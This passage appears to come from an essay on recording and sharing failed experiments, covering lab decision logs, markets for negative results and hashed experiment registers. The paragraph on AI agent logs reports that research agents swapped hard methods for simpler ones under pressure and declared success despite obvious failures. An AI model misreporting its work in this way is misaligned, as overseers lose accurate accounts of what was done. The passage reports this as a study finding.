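Good records make errors easier to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of three AI research systems, inflated half of them and asked other agents to spot the false ones. These agents were more accurate when checking claims from the system that saved its work at each stage and linked results to their origins, though that system's makers designed the test. In the 936-agent society, an editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion. Referees who read only the text had objected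 to corrected papers almost as often as to flawed ones.

Laboratories can't recheck a failure as easily as that, but they can include a positive control, a sample known to give a result, in every experiment. If the control also fails, the experiment was probably carried out incorrectly. If the control works, it is more likely that the idea was wrong or the test was too weak.

Logs kept by AI agents can also misrepresent what failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous machine-learning research with older models, three of which failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. Under pressure, the agents drifted from the planned method, and they sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. When an agent swaps a difficult method for a simple one, any failure it logs is a failure of the simple method. The problem persists in newer agents.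 In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of the 135 papers by agents had integrity defects, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

Even a perfectly labelled log contains no results for experiments that nobody ran, the same gap found in the notebooks that Jia and colleagues studied. A model trained on the log can learn to imitate the laboratory's choices but can't learn whether they were good. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that never used cryo-electron microscopy, an expensive way of imaging frozen molecules, because it didn't own the microscope. A model trained on that laboratory's records would learn that the technique is rarely worth using.

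The essay proposes that laboratories record the evidence they had at the time, the options they considered, the expected result and cost of each, their choice and the reason for it, the result, and how it changed their minds. They would have to write most of this before seeing the result, because hindsight makes a bad guess look like an obvious mistake. The essay also suggests that funders should sometimes pay for the second-choice experiment, ideally on occasions picked at random, because scientists would probably pick cases where they already had doubts.

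Keeping these records takes time, and people who know that others will score them may start tidying them. Air Street Press would rather people spend ten minutes recording each decision honestly than an hour trying to look good. Nobody yet knows whether such records would help a model outside the laboratory that made them. To test this, the essay proposes training one model on papers alone and another on papers plus decision records, then having both rank experiments in unfamiliar projects.

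There is a good case for keeping raw data even when nobody can explain a failure. Ding describes how Kozlov and colleagues used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records, which show the masses of the molecules in a sample. They looked for reactions that nobody had recognised and confirmed some with new experiments. They could do this because the original chemists had kept the data, even though those chemists could not have labelled the results correctly.

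### Who gains from sharing a failure

Writing up a failure takes a researcher's time and brings little reward. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an AI system could write the report automatically and at low cost. They think reporting failures matters more as AI spreads, because if many agents run on similar models and read the same papers, they will tend to have the same ideas and spend money on the same dead ends.

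Making papers easier to write has not obviously led researchers to report more failures so far. Bao and colleagues analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. The timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause. But if people mostly use language models to polish papers they already wanted to write, the models won't lead them to publish the results they would otherwise have left out.

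Payment might encourage researchers to record their failures, but negative results are hard to sell for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow described for information in general. A buyer can't judge what the information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. A company that advertises "this molecule failed as a catalyst" has already given away the most useful part of the result.

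Tomašev and colleagues suggest a public register that contains only a hash of each experiment, which is a short code calculated from the experiment's settings. The same settings always give the same code, but nobody can calculate the settings from the code. Before running an experiment, an AI agent would look up its hash. A match would show that someone had already tried it, and the agent could pay to see the result.

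The scheme has a weakness that Tomašev and colleagues don't discuss. If a reaction has ten possible solvents, ten catalysts and twenty temperatures, a rival could calculate the hashes of all 2,000 combinations in under a second and find out which ones a company had tried. If the company tried one three years ago and has published and patented nothing since, the rival can guess that it failed, without paying. A trusted organisation that compared entries in private would prevent this. Exact matching also misses experiments that are nearly the same, because 100 °C and 101 °C give unrelated hashes unless everyone agrees how to round. The researchers do recognise that laboratories would first need a common way of describing experiments.

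Paying for failures also encourages people to produce them. Someone could run large numbers of pointless experiments to collect fees, or invent failures to steer competitors away from a good idea. The proposed remedy is a deposit that the seller loses if an audit shows the result was false. If auditors check one result in twenty, a cheat keeps the fee 19 times out of 20, so the deposit has to be more than 19 times the fee to make cheating unprofitable on average. A laboratory that asks $1,000 for a result would have to lock up over $19,000. Tomašev and colleagues accept that deposits favour rich institutions. Auditors would also face the labelling problem, because they would have to tell a lie from an honest failure caused by a contaminated reagent.

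Incentives are easier to arrange inside a single organisation. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a population of about ten thousand AI researchers whose laboratories compete for computing time. The system awards time for proposals, before anyone has a result, so a laboratory isn't penalised for a negative one. The system also saves the reasons agents write down when they decide not to pursue an idea, a record human researchers hardly ever leave. These reasons would show a later reader whether an idea had been overlooked or rejected, although they provide no outcome data because nobody ran the experiment. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet decided whether a well-run negative result should improve an agent's reputation.

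Sharing can also do harm. When the organisers of the 936-agent society showed agents each other's scores in controlled trials, the agents converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Tomašev and colleagues cite similar evidence that records of failure speed up research by ruling out dead ends, but can stop agents from retrying an idea under slightly different conditions. If Glasgow's twenty failed suspensions had been in a shared database, a cautious agent might have advised the next group against trying sapphire.

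Competition will probably keep the most valuable logs private for some time. In von Hippel's model, rival firms trade know-how when they gain little by keeping it secret, but a leading AI company may gain a great deal by keeping its failed experiments secret. Meta built OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier, so Meta's logbook revealed little that the strongest competitor lacked. DeepSeek disclosed failures from developing a model that was close to the best of its time, but it described only two, briefly.
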